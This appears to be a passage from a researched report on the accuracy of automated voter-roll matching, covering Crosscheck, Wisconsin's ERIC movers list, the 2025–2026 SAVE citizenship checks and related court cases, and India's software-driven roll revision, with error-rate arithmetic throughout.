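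The true figure is probably lower still, because a mistake in the voting records can look like a double vote. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that if 1.3 percent of vote records were wrong in this way, errors would account for nearly all the apparent double votes. To check whether that rate was plausible, they compared paper poll books from 47 Philadelphia precincts in 2010 with the electronic file. About 1 percent of the people who had not signed were recorded as having voted. At that rate the national estimate would drop to one in 13,000, but one city's error rate can't be assumed to hold nationally. The comparison also would not have caught a mistake like the one in Jeter's case, which was in the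 poll book itself. The national estimate would miss anyone who voted twice under different names.

### Three hundred votes for each double vote

One state, Iowa, gave the researchers Crosscheck matches that showed whether the last four Social Security digits agreed. Before the 2012 election, Crosscheck had sent Iowa 100,140 pairs of registrations. The digits were known for both in 34,900 of those pairs.

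| Pairs with known digits, 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one used, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither used | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| **Total** | **25,987** | **8,913** |

About three in four of the pairs the rule matched were one person with two registrations. In 1,483 pairs, both registrations had been used to vote, and 7 of those pairs, or 0.5 percent, were one person who had voted twice. The rule was much less accurate at finding double voters because they are much rarer than people with two registrations. Many people leave an old registration behind when they move, but hardly any of them vote with it. The 0.5 percent result also supports the statistical method, which had predicted 0.6 percent for these states.

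Indiana had told local officials to cancel a registration if another state had a later one with the same name and birth date. Goel and colleagues tested that policy on the Iowa pairs. Even if officials applied it only where the Social Security digits agreed, it would have cancelled 2,542 registrations that people used to cast their only vote, and prevented at most 7 double votes. That puts more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented. Cancelling the earlier registration in the other column too would have endangered up to 3,154 more votes and raised the ratio to about 800 to one.

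The earlier registration is often the current one because people move back. If someone registers in Iowa, moves away, votes elsewhere and then returns, Iowa may restore their old record with its original date. States also differ in whether the registration date is when the voter first registered or when the record last changed.

The usual formula for counts gives seven a 95 percent range of about 3 to 14, so the ratio could be anywhere from 180 to 900. The pairs with known digits are also not a random sample. But even with ten times as many double votes, the policy would have endangered about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote it stopped. In 65 percent of the pairs, at least one record lacked the digits, so an official would have had no quick way to tell a good match from a bad one.

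Crosscheck ended because of a privacy lawsuit rather than its error rate. The ACLU of Kansas sued after the programme exposed the personal information of nearly 1,000 Kansas voters (ACLU of Kansas, 2019). Kansas agreed in a settlement not to restart Crosscheck without better security, and it has not run since. A federal appeals court also ruled against Indiana's policy of using Crosscheck to remove voters who had not confirmed that they were ineligible.

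The approach has since come back. Manion and Kimball (2026), in *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC*, report that eleven states now share their rolls through the Alabama Voter Integrity Database, which has no technical staff to help with matching. Manion and Kimball consider the database similar to Crosscheck.

### Wisconsin's movers list

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) is a non-profit that states set up in 2012. Its members send it their voter rolls and driver records, and it adds Social Security death records and the Postal Service's change-of-address file. It then tells each state which voters may have died, moved or registered twice. Its data include driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers, which give it far more information for matching records than Crosscheck's three fields.

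In October 2017 ERIC told the Wisconsin Elections Commission that 341,855 registered voters might have moved. The commission mailed each of them a postcard. Only 6,153 people replied that they still lived at the same address, and the commission took the other 335,702 off the roll. Some of them turned up to vote in February 2018. The commission then restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data. It listed the remaining voters in separate "movers poll books" for the April, August and November elections. Anyone listed could vote by signing the book to certify that they still lived at the old address.

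Those signatures gave Huber and colleagues ground truth independent of the matching software. ERIC's agreement bars states from giving outsiders the list of flagged voters, but Wisconsin law makes poll books public. The researchers collected the books from a random sample of precincts and looked up 60,145 listed voters in the state's file. Of these, 1,695 had voted at the supposedly outdated address. After weighting the sample to represent the state and allowing for people who had received a new registration number, they estimated that about 4 percent of the voters in the books had been wrongly listed and had voted from the same address.

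That 4 percent is a lower bound because people who had not moved but did not vote left no evidence that they had stayed. Only about 41 percent of registered voters in Wisconsin cast a ballot in those three elections with the registration they held in February. The 4 percent also leaves out the 12,133 people whom the commission had restored before it printed the books.

To better estimate how many listed people had not moved, Huber and colleagues looked only at those who voted somewhere in Wisconsin in 2018. About 9 percent of them voted at the old address. This is likely an upper bound, because voters who stayed are easier to trace than voters who moved. A rough check gives the same figure. If people who had not moved voted at the statewide rate of 41 percent, the 4 percent of listed people who voted at the old address would imply that about 9 percent of the list had not moved. Voting at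 the old address is a slightly imperfect measure, since a few people may have moved and returned to their old polling place to vote.

The postcard corrected few of these mistakes. About 28,000 people, or 8 percent of the original list, returned it, were restored by the commission or voted at their old address. If none of them had moved, only about one in five of the people known to be wrongly flagged had sent back the card. By comparison, voters or second reviewers in Washington State cured about 60 percent of challenged ballots. A voter who has just mailed a ballot has more reason to open a letter about it than someone who gets an unexpected postcard, and some recipients of the Wisconsin postcard took it for junk mail or a scam.

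### The gap by race

Huber and colleagues estimated the probability that each listed registrant belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They found that 2.7 percent of White registrants in the movers books had voted at the flagged address, compared with 6.5 percent of minority registrants. Differences in turnout do not explain this gap. Among listed registrants who voted, about 10 percent of White voters did so at the flagged address, compared with more than 17 percent of Hispanic voters and more than 21 percent of Black voters.

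Accounting for apartments and large households barely changed the gap, although the researchers had expected these to be the cause because apartment numbers and shared surnames make addresses harder to match. Their remaining explanation is that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of several addresses is the latest, but they had no records of past moves to test this. Comparing voters within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third. Everyone in the books had also not answered a postcard, so the gap may come partly from the mailing and partly from the matching.

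Most of the people ERIC flagged had moved, and Huber and colleagues did not conclude that states should stop using it. They doubted that any method could avoid wrong removals without leaving many outdated registrations in place. They recommended several attempts to reach each voter. They also suggested treating the 83,743 people whose postcards came back undelivered differently from the 251,959 who did not answer, because undelivered mail is better evidence of a move than an unanswered postcard.

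### What happened to the list

In 2019 ERIC flagged another 232,579 Wisconsin voters, and this time the commission left them on the roll. A conservative law group sued to have them removed. According to the Associated Press, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 5–2 for the commission in April 2021 because the law in question applied to local officials. The ruling did not depend on how accurate the list was.

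During the delay, many of the flagged voters showed whether they had moved. According to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Elections Commission Deactivates More Than 205,000 Voters*, 136,800 registered at a new address, and 16,390, or 7 percent of the list, updated or confirmed their registration at the same address. About 11 percent of the voters in these two groups had therefore been wrongly flagged, close to the 9 percent from 2018. After the April 2021 election, 69,441 flagged voters remained. None of them had voted in the 2020 presidential election, and 37,587 were already due to come off the roll because they had not voted for four years. The commission still writes to suspected movers, but it no longer has to deactivate people who do not reply.

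Ohio, which has left ERIC, lets outsiders check a removal list before it takes effect. In 2019 the state published a list of 235,000 names. A data analyst found mistakes in it, and officials acknowledged that about 20 percent of the names should not have been there. In *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw followed the 158,857 names on the 2024 list through 14 copies of the state's voter file. Between 1 and 1.5 percent were back on the roll under the same name and address by early November, but the rate was 7 percent in Warren and 9 percent in Girard. This too is a lower bound on the error rate, because it counts only people who noticed and acted. The Ohio list was mostly people who had been inactive for at least four years, so its lower rate does not prove that Ohio matches records better than Wisconsin.

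Nine states have left ERIC since 2022, and one of them, Virginia, has rejoined. Manion and Kimball interviewed 17 election officials, mostly local, in states that had left. The officials disagreed about whether their lists were now less accurate, but consistently said that keeping them accurate took more work. All who gave an opinion on rejoining wanted to.

### Learned matching in 2025 and 2026

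ERIC is the nearest documented case of learned matching in American roll maintenance. Its software comes from Senzing, a company that grew out of an IBM project. ERIC describes the software as using "entity-centric learning", in which matching improves as more records arrive. For example, a driver record with both an old and a new address might connect two voter records that had too little in common to match on their own. Senzing (2020) uses the term AI for "systems that act smart", whether or not they learn, and says its own software learns through experience. Neither ERIC nor Senzing describes a model trained on pairs of records that people have labelled as matches, and the learning may consist only of building a fuller profile of each person.

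Researchers use statistical models to estimate the probability that two voter records belong to the same person. Goel and colleagues considered using these models to detect double voting but decided against it. The models make more errors when few people appear in both lists, and researchers usually accept a match only if its probability is above about 0.75. Two vote records with the same name and birth date had less than a 5 percent chance of belonging to one person, so even with correct estimates, researchers would reject nearly every pair, including the few real double votes.

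Other tools have been called AI without evidence that they use a learned model. ELLY is the successor to EagleAI, a program that activists used to challenge thousands of registrations. Campaign Legal Center's *ELLY and Psephos* (2026), a critical briefing by a voting-rights group, quotes a promoter who described ELLY as artificial intelligence. According to the briefing, ELLY compares voter rolls with change-of-address lists, obituaries and property records. The data lack full birth dates, driver's licence numbers and Social Security numbers, according to *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, 2026).

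Anne Dover, the elections director of Cherokee County, Georgia, checked ELLY against official records. It had flagged her spouse as a possible double voter and a board member's living wife as possibly dead. Its list of 50 voters at supposedly non-residential addresses was also wrong. Dover did not draw a random sample, so her findings can't be used to estimate ELLY's overall error rate. ELLY's creator, Rick Richards, accepts that it produces false matches and says officials decide what to do with them. In June 2026 an investigator for Georgia's State Election Board sent Chatham County about 220 registrations that ELLY had flagged, with instructions to investigate all of them.

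ERIC's software is also hard to audit because each new record can change how the program groups the old ones, so running it again a month later may give a different list. To test a past decision, an auditor would need a copy of the data as it stood that day, which ERIC's members may not give to outsiders without a court order.

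## The SAVE citizenship checks of 2025 and 2026

Wisconsin's list concerned where voters lived. Citizenship is harder to check, because the United States has no complete register of its citizens and most states rely on the voter's sworn statement. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rebuilt its SAVE service so that states could compare their whole voter rolls with federal records. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) reports that the new version had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. Local officials who looked into the flagged voters found that many were citizens.

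### From a spreadsheet to an answer

Congress ordered the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) service in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that for nearly four decades SAVE mainly searched DHS's own immigration records. Officials entered one person at a time, usually with a DHS identifier such as an alien registration number. The service could not ordinarily confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because DHS had no file on them. Five states sued in 2024 and 2025, complaining that SAVE could not answer most of their requests.

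In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials a way to check citizenship, and the new version opened on 22 May. It accepts Social Security numbers and long lists of people, and it searches the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which cover most Americans. In November, USCIS (2025), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, announced that the last four digits of the number would be enough. A check of a voter roll now works like this:

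1. The state fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number, and DHS identifier if it has one.
2. DHS sends the list to the SSA, which reports whether the number, name and birth date each match its file. It also returns the citizenship code in the file, which may show a citizen, one of several kinds of noncitizen, or nothing.
3. If the file matches but does not show a living citizen, SAVE looks for a DHS identifier in the state's request or in the SSA's file. If it finds one, it searches 16 more federal systems.
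4. If those systems do not confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case by hand and may consult paper records.

If the state doesn't have a DHS identifier, the search stops after the SSA replies. The state may then get a message asking for an "immigration enumerator", which is the missing identifier.

Under DHS's standard agreement, a state must contact the voter for proof of citizenship when SAVE returns any result other than "U.S. citizen". Before removing anyone, the state must give notice and a hearing, or whatever other process the law requires. USCIS also tells states in a fact sheet not to treat a result as conclusive proof that someone is a noncitizen, according to Biometric Update's *USCIS expands program to verify voter citizenship using partial Social Security numbers*.

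### Why a database lookup makes a classifier's errors

In its documented steps, SAVE matches database records under fixed rules, and a person completes some searches. None of these steps uses a model that learns from data, so SAVE is not AI in the sense that signature software is.

SAVE sorts voters into those it confirms and those it does not, so it makes the same two kinds of error as a classifier. It can flag a citizen (a false rejection) or confirm a noncitizen (a false acceptance), for example one who registered with a citizen's name, birth date and Social Security number. Unlike signature software, SAVE has no threshold that officials can adjust. Its errors depend mostly on whether the stored record is correct. False matches between people with the same name and birth date matter less because SAVE also compares Social Security digits.

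The main known cause of false rejections is an out-of-date SSA record. Many immigrants apply for a Social Security number soon after they arrive, and the SSA records them as noncitizens. If they later naturalise as citizens, the law doesn't require them to tell the SSA, so the noncitizen status can stay in the file until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. The SSA warned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but "may not be current" if others used it later. In internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, DHS acknowledged that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could cause false results.

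DHS grants most naturalisations, so its files should often correct the mistake. But SAVE searches those files only if it has a DHS identifier, and election offices rarely have one. Whether SAVE finds the correct record can therefore depend on whether the SSA stored the person's alien registration number.

The errors concentrate on naturalised citizens because their citizenship has changed, which makes old records wrong. Old records are usually still right for people born in the United States. One naturalised citizen, a Virginia voter whom the court calls J. Doe 6, tried to correct the SSA's record before the November 2025 election but failed.

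Other gaps affect some people who have been citizens since birth or childhood. The SSA began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *Proof of Citizenship*, so its data on older Americans is incomplete. Records may also miss a foreign-born child of American parents if the child never applied for a certificate of citizenship.

### What states and counties found

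Texas checked its whole roll of 18 million voters in autumn 2025, according to Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). The state sent its counties a list of 2,724 potential noncitizens, about one in 6,600 voters. Votebeat asked 24 counties what they had found, and those that replied had together identified at least 33 citizens on the list. That count covers only some counties and only the people whose citizenship they had established.

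Some of the best evidence about the flagged voters was already in the state's own files. The Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, is supposed to ask for proof of citizenship when people register to vote there. In 11 counties, at least 218 people on the list had registered through the department. In Travis County, which contains Austin, they made up 26 of the 97 people flagged. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over SAVE said that a quarter of Travis County's matches had already proved their citizenship, and Texas did not dispute it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a clerk may have failed to ask for the proof. After the state reported further findings, Celia Israel, the county official in charge of voter registration, questioned both SAVE's accuracy and the department's registration process.

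SAVE flagged 74 voters in Boone County, Missouri. The county clerk, Brianna Lennon, told ProPublica that she checked their registration forms. The second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, and his form had the initials of the member of her staff who helped him. More than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens.

Florida investigated the citizenship of more than 835 people and judged 198 of them "likely noncitizens", according to PolitiFact. The 198 equal about one in 67,000 of the state's 13.3 million registered voters. The result does not measure SAVE's accuracy, because investigators used it together with licence records and other documents, and it does not establish that the others investigated were citizens.

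| Group | People flagged or investigated | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|---|
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | About a quarter had already proved their citizenship |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |
| Florida, using several methods | more than 835 | 198 were likely noncitizens |

A wider examination published in December 2026 found that 22 percent of flagged people were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). If that share held for all 28,635 people in the government's total, SAVE would have flagged about 6,300 citizens.

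Several states published only the number of suspected noncitizens they found. Louisiana reported 79 who had voted in elections going back to the 1980s, and Tennessee referred to the FBI 42 who had cast ballots, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Montana found 23 potential noncitizens in its first days of checking, and some of them had voted in recent elections, the Daily Inter Lake reported. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of voters checked and the results of a follow-up.

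### The arithmetic for Texas

Texas's figures show how an accurate system can produce a list with many errors. If the Travis County share held statewide, 681 of the 2,724 people on the list would be citizens. Among 18 million voters, nearly all citizens, that is one wrong flag for every 26,000 voters.

| Share of flagged people who are citizens | Citizens on the Texas list | Wrong flags among citizens checked |
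|---|---|---|
| 22 percent, as in the December 2026 examination | 599 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 25 percent, as in Travis County | 681 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 50 percent, just below the Boone County result | 1,362 | 1 in 13,000 |

Neither county is a random sample, so the true share for Texas could be outside this range. Even in the last row, 99.99 percent of citizens would pass the check, but half of the people flagged would be citizens. Supporters of SAVE who cite the first number and critics who cite the second can both be right.

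Suppose that SAVE flagged 2,043 actual noncitizens in Texas, the rest of the list in the Travis County row. Wrongly flagged citizens would outnumber them if the error rate among citizens exceeded one in 8,800. At one in 1,000, the list would include 18,000 citizens. Washington's rejected signatures followed the same pattern.

An average over all voters also hides differences in risk between groups. If naturalised citizens made up one in 20 Texas voters and accounted for all 681 errors, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about one in 1,300 of them. A county with many naturalised voters should therefore expect more wrong flags than an average county of the same size.

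The number of noncitizens among the people flagged is also uncertain, because someone who never answers a letter may still be a citizen. If officials count everyone they cannot clear as a noncitizen, the system will look more accurate than it is.

### The dispute over accuracy

USCIS calls SAVE "secure" and "reliable" and said in December 2025 that it was doing exactly what it was supposed to do. The Department of Justice argued to the Supreme Court that SAVE never states that a person is not a citizen, only that the government cannot confirm that they are. States decide what to do next and must follow their own laws. The department also argued that the rebuilt system is more accurate than the old one because it can confirm millions of citizens whom the old one could not. It added that, out of tens of millions of checks, the plaintiffs had found only four of their members whom a state had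 asked for proof of citizenship.

The new SAVE can make better use of federal records than the old system and still put more citizens at risk of removal. Someone whom it fails to confirm would probably have failed the old check too, but states seldom ran their rolls through the old system because it needed DHS identifiers and took one name at a time. Once a state checks everybody, an error that nobody would have noticed results in a letter to the voter.

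The claim that SAVE never calls anyone a noncitizen is weaker. According to the June 2026 district court opinion in the case, SAVE can return "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status that only noncitizens hold. The department also cited the 28,635 flags as evidence that SAVE helps to detect ineligible voters. The four voters in the lawsuit are only those the plaintiffs found among their own members, so they don't show the total number of errors. Travis County alone had about six times as many.

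Some state officials also reported faulty data in July 2026, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026). Singh (2026), in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, warned that misuse of the tool could disenfranchise citizens and erode trust in elections. Another objection is that the system compromises privacy, because when a state submits only four digits of a Social Security number and the SSA finds a match, the SSA gives DHS the full number. Fair Elections Center (2025) also objected to DHS's plan to add data from state driver's licence agencies, and noted that some states were already using the results to open criminal investigations.

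The December 2026 report described in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) judged SAVE flawed but valuable as a first screen. The Texas figures support that view, provided that someone then checks the flagged names. Reducing 18 million names to 2,724 is useful to an investigator, but if a quarter of those 2,724 people were citizens, cancelling all of their registrations would remove about 680 citizens from the rolls.

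### The courts

The League of Women Voters, three state affiliates and a privacy organisation sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington ruled the rebuilt system unlawful because it violated the Social Security Act's confidentiality rules and the Privacy Act's limits on data sharing, and because the agencies had started it without first asking for public comment. DHS then switched the system off.

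Two weeks later, a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to restore some of the features for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had settled an earlier lawsuit in exchange for them. For part of the summer, only those four states had the restored features.

On 4 September, the appeals court refused by two votes to one to suspend Sooknanan's order. On 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended it while the appeal continues, with three justices dissenting. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the order stopped the government from using SAVE for "individualized inquiries" before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens whose registrations states might cancel.

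None of these decisions settles whether SAVE is accurate enough for voter rolls. Sooknanan called the citizenship data unreliable, and the errors mattered to whether the plaintiffs could sue. But she did not decide their claims under the Privacy Act's accuracy requirements, because she had already ruled for them on other grounds.

The Supreme Court's order came 39 days before the 3 November election, too late for most states to make much use of it. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported on 28 September that the search for noncitizens had not led to enough removals to meaningfully affect the midterms. States could use the rebuilt system again after the election, but its legality still depended on the appeal.

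### Notice and time to reply

Like a signature cure, a notice can work as an audit. If a flagged voter sends a naturalisation certificate, the office learns that the flag was wrong. Counting those replies would give each state a minimum error rate at almost no cost.

Texas's notices give voters 30 days to send proof of citizenship. Four naturalised members of the League received these notices or lost their registrations after the SAVE check. Two sent proof and stayed on the roll. The other two were still off the roll when they gave evidence to the court, and one of them had learned of the cancellation only after it happened.

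About one in five wrongly listed voters in Wisconsin returned their postcards. If the 681 citizens on the Texas list replied at the same rate, about 136 would keep their registrations and 545 would lose them. A letter that threatens cancellation probably gets more replies than a postcard, but it asks for a document that the voter may have to search for or replace.

Offices can reduce this risk by checking their own files before they write to anyone, as Lennon did in Boone County. Texas could have compared all 2,724 names with the Department of Public Safety's records at the start. The Secretary of State's office did not answer when Votebeat asked whether it planned to do so.

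### Provisional ballots

A provisional ballot is kept apart until officials decide whether the voter was eligible. Federal law requires polling places in most states to offer one to people who say they are registered but are not on the voter list. Its main advantage for SAVE is that officials can check the voter's citizenship before deciding whether to count the ballot.

Provisional ballots could also help measure errors. A state could publish how many came from people it had removed from the rolls after a SAVE check, and how many of those people proved to be citizens. But this would miss citizens who stayed home because they received a cancellation letter, and those who normally vote by mail and never received a ballot. An eligible citizen's provisional ballot may also not be counted if state law treats the cancellation as valid.

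### The 90-day rule

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires states to finish any programme that "systematically" removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. For the November 2026 election, the deadline was 5 August. The rule gives wrongly removed voters time to discover the mistake and register again, though it does not make the list more accurate. States may still remove individual voters after the deadline, for example at the voter's request.

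Two federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers noncitizens, and another has held that it does not. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide the question in *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*. The Trump administration and Republican state officials argue that the rule protects only people who were properly registered, and that noncitizens never were.

That argument assumes that officials already know who is a noncitizen, which is what the SAVE check is supposed to find out. If a quarter of the people on a list are citizens, lifting the deadline for the list lifts it for those citizens as well. The closer the election, the less time they would have to respond.

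The exception for individual cases is similarly hard to apply. The Supreme Court's majority allowed the new SAVE to operate partly so that officials could make individual inquiries within the 90 days. A clerk who looks up one voter after receiving evidence about that person is plainly making an individual inquiry. But if a state runs its whole roll through SAVE in July and reviews the flagged voters one by one in September, each review is individual, while the selection was systematic. Whether such reviews count as individual matters most to naturalised citizens, because bulk checks bring their old SSA records to officials' attention.

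All three safeguards apply only to people whom SAVE fails to confirm. They provide no evidence about noncitizens among the 65 million voters it confirmed, since a voter who passes the check receives no notice and has no reason to cast a provisional ballot. To estimate how many SAVE missed, officials would have to check the citizenship of a sample of confirmed voters against other evidence, such as birth certificates or passports.

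## India's voter list revision: software flags on a national roll

In December 2025, software flagged more than one in six of the roughly 77 million voters in the Indian state of West Bengal, compared with about one in 6,600 flagged by the SAVE check in Texas. The Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, was rebuilding the rolls in what it called the Special Intensive Revision. Flagged voters who received notices had to prove their eligibility with documents. There is no known published test of the software's accuracy from before the notices went out.

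### Linking voters to a 20-year-old roll

The commission began in Bihar in June 2025, a few months before a state election. It treated the state's 2003 roll as evidence of eligibility and required documents from anyone not on it, according to *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (Kant, 2026), the Supreme Court judgment that later upheld the revision. Bihar's roll fell from 78.9 million names to 72.4 million in the draft and ended at 74.2 million.

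In the second phase, which covered twelve more states and territories, the commission let voters skip the documents if they could link themselves or a relative to the 2002–2004 roll. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar presented this "mapping" as a way to move the burden of proof from citizens to the database. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*, the revision had removed more than 130 million names across India by October 2026.

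In West Bengal, the process worked like this:

1. The commission converted the 2002 roll, which was in Bengali script, into a data file.
2. Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling place, visited homes, linked voters to entries on the old roll and typed the details into an app.
3. Software compared each link with the old roll. It flagged what the commission called "logical discrepancies", such as a parent too close in age to the child.
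4. Election officials sent notices to flagged voters, and to those with no link at all, calling them to a hearing.

Most public knowledge of the software comes from The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists who obtained internal lists and watched officials at work. The commission did not answer their questions.

| Task | Kind of software | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
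| Converting the old rolls | Character recognition and conversion between scripts, probably with learned models | Which programs the commission used and how often they erred |
| Checking ages and family size | Fixed rules | The exact limits |
| Comparing names | Not described | How much difference in spelling it tolerates |
| Finding similar voter records | Machine learning, according to The Reporters' Collective | How similar two records must be |
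| Finding similar photographs | Face recognition, which usually relies on learned models | The threshold and the number of false matches |

Accounts differ even on the fixed rules. The Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), an order of 19 January, lists some of them from documents the parties filed. The Reporters' Collective gives slightly different limits for West Bengal and, in an earlier investigation, for Uttar Pradesh.

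| Reason for a flag | Court order, West Bengal | Reporters' Collective, West Bengal | Reporters' Collective, Uttar Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap with a parent | More than 50 years | Under 15 or over 45 years | Under 18 or over 45 years |
| Age gap with a grandparent | Under 40 years | Under 40 years | 50 years or less |
| Voters linked to one person | More than six | More than six | Not reported |

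The limits may have changed during the exercise, or officials may have described them imprecisely. Either way, an outsider with both rolls could not reproduce the list of flags, whereas anyone can reproduce an Australian Senate count from the published preferences.

### How eligible voters came to be flagged

Differences in how names were written caused many of the false flags. The software compared Bengali entries from 2002 with English ones from 2025, and Bengali names have several accepted English spellings. The Reporters' Collective gives the example of a person recorded as both Chowdhury and Choudhary. In Uttar Pradesh, a father listed as B.N. Rao on one roll and Bhanu Nath Rao on the other would also produce a flag.

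Errors in the data file added to the problem. eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to 'Byneerjnzee'* takes its title from one garbled surname. If a program misreads just 1 percent of characters, a 12-letter name has an 11 percent chance of containing a mistake. If the rule required exact matches, these errors alone would flag about 8 million of the roughly 71 million voters on West Bengal's draft roll.

The family rules can flag real, ordinary families. Booth-level officers accepted links to grandparents as well as parents, so a man on the 2002 roll with three children, each with three children of their own, could have nine grandchildren linked to him, more than the limit of six.

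The commission defended these rules with extreme cases. It told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that two people on the old roll had more than 200 voters linked to them as children, and that seven had more than 100 (quoted in a press report archived by Kerala Law Academy, 2026). Those links cannot all be right, so the check did find bad data. But a false link does not show that the voter is ineligible, because a booth-level officer may have picked the wrong person from the old roll. Flagging such a family also flags the person's real children.

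### What the commission knew about accuracy

The commission had reason to doubt the flags before most of the hearings. The Reporters' Collective reported that on 29 December 2025 the office of West Bengal's chief electoral officer, the commission's senior official in the state, wrote to district officials that the software was producing faulty results because the 2002 roll had not been converted accurately. The office added that some voters might not need to attend a hearing even if a notice existed. The commission also admitted that a technical fault had marked some voters as unlinked after officers had linked them, according to Prabal in *Election Commission makes rare admission of technical glitch in West Bengal*.

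A senior state-level official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the conversion was "95% accurate or 60% accurate". Differences between states also suggest that the flags depended heavily on the data. In December 2025 the software flagged 17 percent of voters in West Bengal and 41 percent in Madhya Pradesh. Madhya Pradesh seems unlikely to have had more than twice West Bengal's share of doubtful voters, although its families and records may differ in ways that the rules pick up.

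The closest thing to a sample audit in the commission's October 2025 order was a "super-check", in which observers reviewed 250 voter forms. It tested the work of local officials rather than the software. Even if 250 randomly chosen forms contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about 3,000 voters in a constituency of 250,000. Officers could have tested the flags for less than the hearings cost by visiting a few hundred randomly chosen flagged voters in each state and recording how many were eligible and which rule had flagged each one.

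### Duplicates, photographs and Telangana

For years, the commission had used software to find duplicate registrations. Its system compares names, relatives' names, addresses, ages and photographs. The Reporters' Collective explains that the commission's manual required officials to notify the voter and hold a hearing before deleting a suspected duplicate.

On 24 November 2025, the commission told the Supreme Court that the matching software's results had been "variable" and that many suspected entries "were not found to be duplicates". This is unusually frank evidence from a user of such software, although the commission gave no error rate. Eight days later, the software was running again in the second phase, and officials told The Reporters' Collective that they had no written procedure for resolving its flags. West Bengal's election office had meanwhile announced face recognition software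 for the state, according to The Statesman's *ECI takes AI route to weed out duplicate voters in Bengal*.

Leaving the software off also had drawbacks. The commission had not used the duplicate search for Bihar's final roll. The Reporters' Collective ran its own comparison on that roll and found 1.4 million suspicious entries, of which 340,000 matched another entry exactly on name, relative's name and age. Some must be different people who match by chance, but the list would have given officials specific entries to check.

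In 2026 the commission introduced the photograph and record searches in the southern state of Telangana (Akula, 2026, *AI helps ECI detect duplicate voters during electoral roll revision in Telangana*). The state had already had a dispute over software and missing voters. In 2015, officials there linked voter records to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, as part of a national effort to clean the rolls. The Supreme Court's limits on the use of Aadhaar halted the effort that August. At the state election in December 2018, many people found that their names had disappeared, and the state's chief electoral officer apologised. Srinivas Kodali, a privacy researcher, asked the High Court to make officials explain how the software had worked. Officials were also removing people who had died or moved, so the missing names alone do not prove that the linking caused the deletions. Without a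 record of which names the software had selected, nobody could tell the two kinds of deletion apart.

### From 13 million flags to the final roll

The number of flags in West Bengal changed repeatedly. It fell from 13.1 million in mid-December to 9.5 million by 2 January, when the commission told the press that only 2.4 million of those voters would receive notices. The commission published no explanation of how it had resolved the rest. By 19 January, the Supreme Court put the number of notices at about 14 million.

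| West Bengal | Number |
|---|---|
| Voters before the revision | about 77 million |
| Names removed by January 2026, before the hearings ended | nearly 5.8 million |
| Notices by 19 January 2026 | about 14.0 million |
| Notices that concerned logical discrepancies | about 13.6 million |
| Total fall in the roll | 8.39 million |
| Appeals by excluded voters, September 2026 | 2.2 million |
| Appeals against voters who stayed on, September 2026 | 1.6 million |
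| Appeals decided by 21 September 2026 | 126,194 |

The figure for the January deletions comes from Supreme Today's *Transparency in Voter Verification During Electoral Roll Revisions*. Those deletions were mostly of people whom booth-level officers had marked absent, moved, dead or registered twice. Subtracting them from the total leaves about 2.6 million names removed later, or fewer than one in five of the people who had received notices. The real share is somewhat higher because new registrations offset some deletions, but most people called to prove their eligibility did so.

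Officials had little chance to examine each case at the hearings. In one constituency, a registration officer had issued nearly 50,000 notices, about 45,000 of them for logical discrepancies. In another office, a data entry operator who checked the voters' documents handled 300 to 350 cases a day, or about a minute and a half each. A change to the commission's software removed the button that had let the registration officer approve a voter, so more senior officials had to clear the case first. Officials had no written instructions on which documents would settle a discrepancy, and neighbouring constituencies applied different rules.

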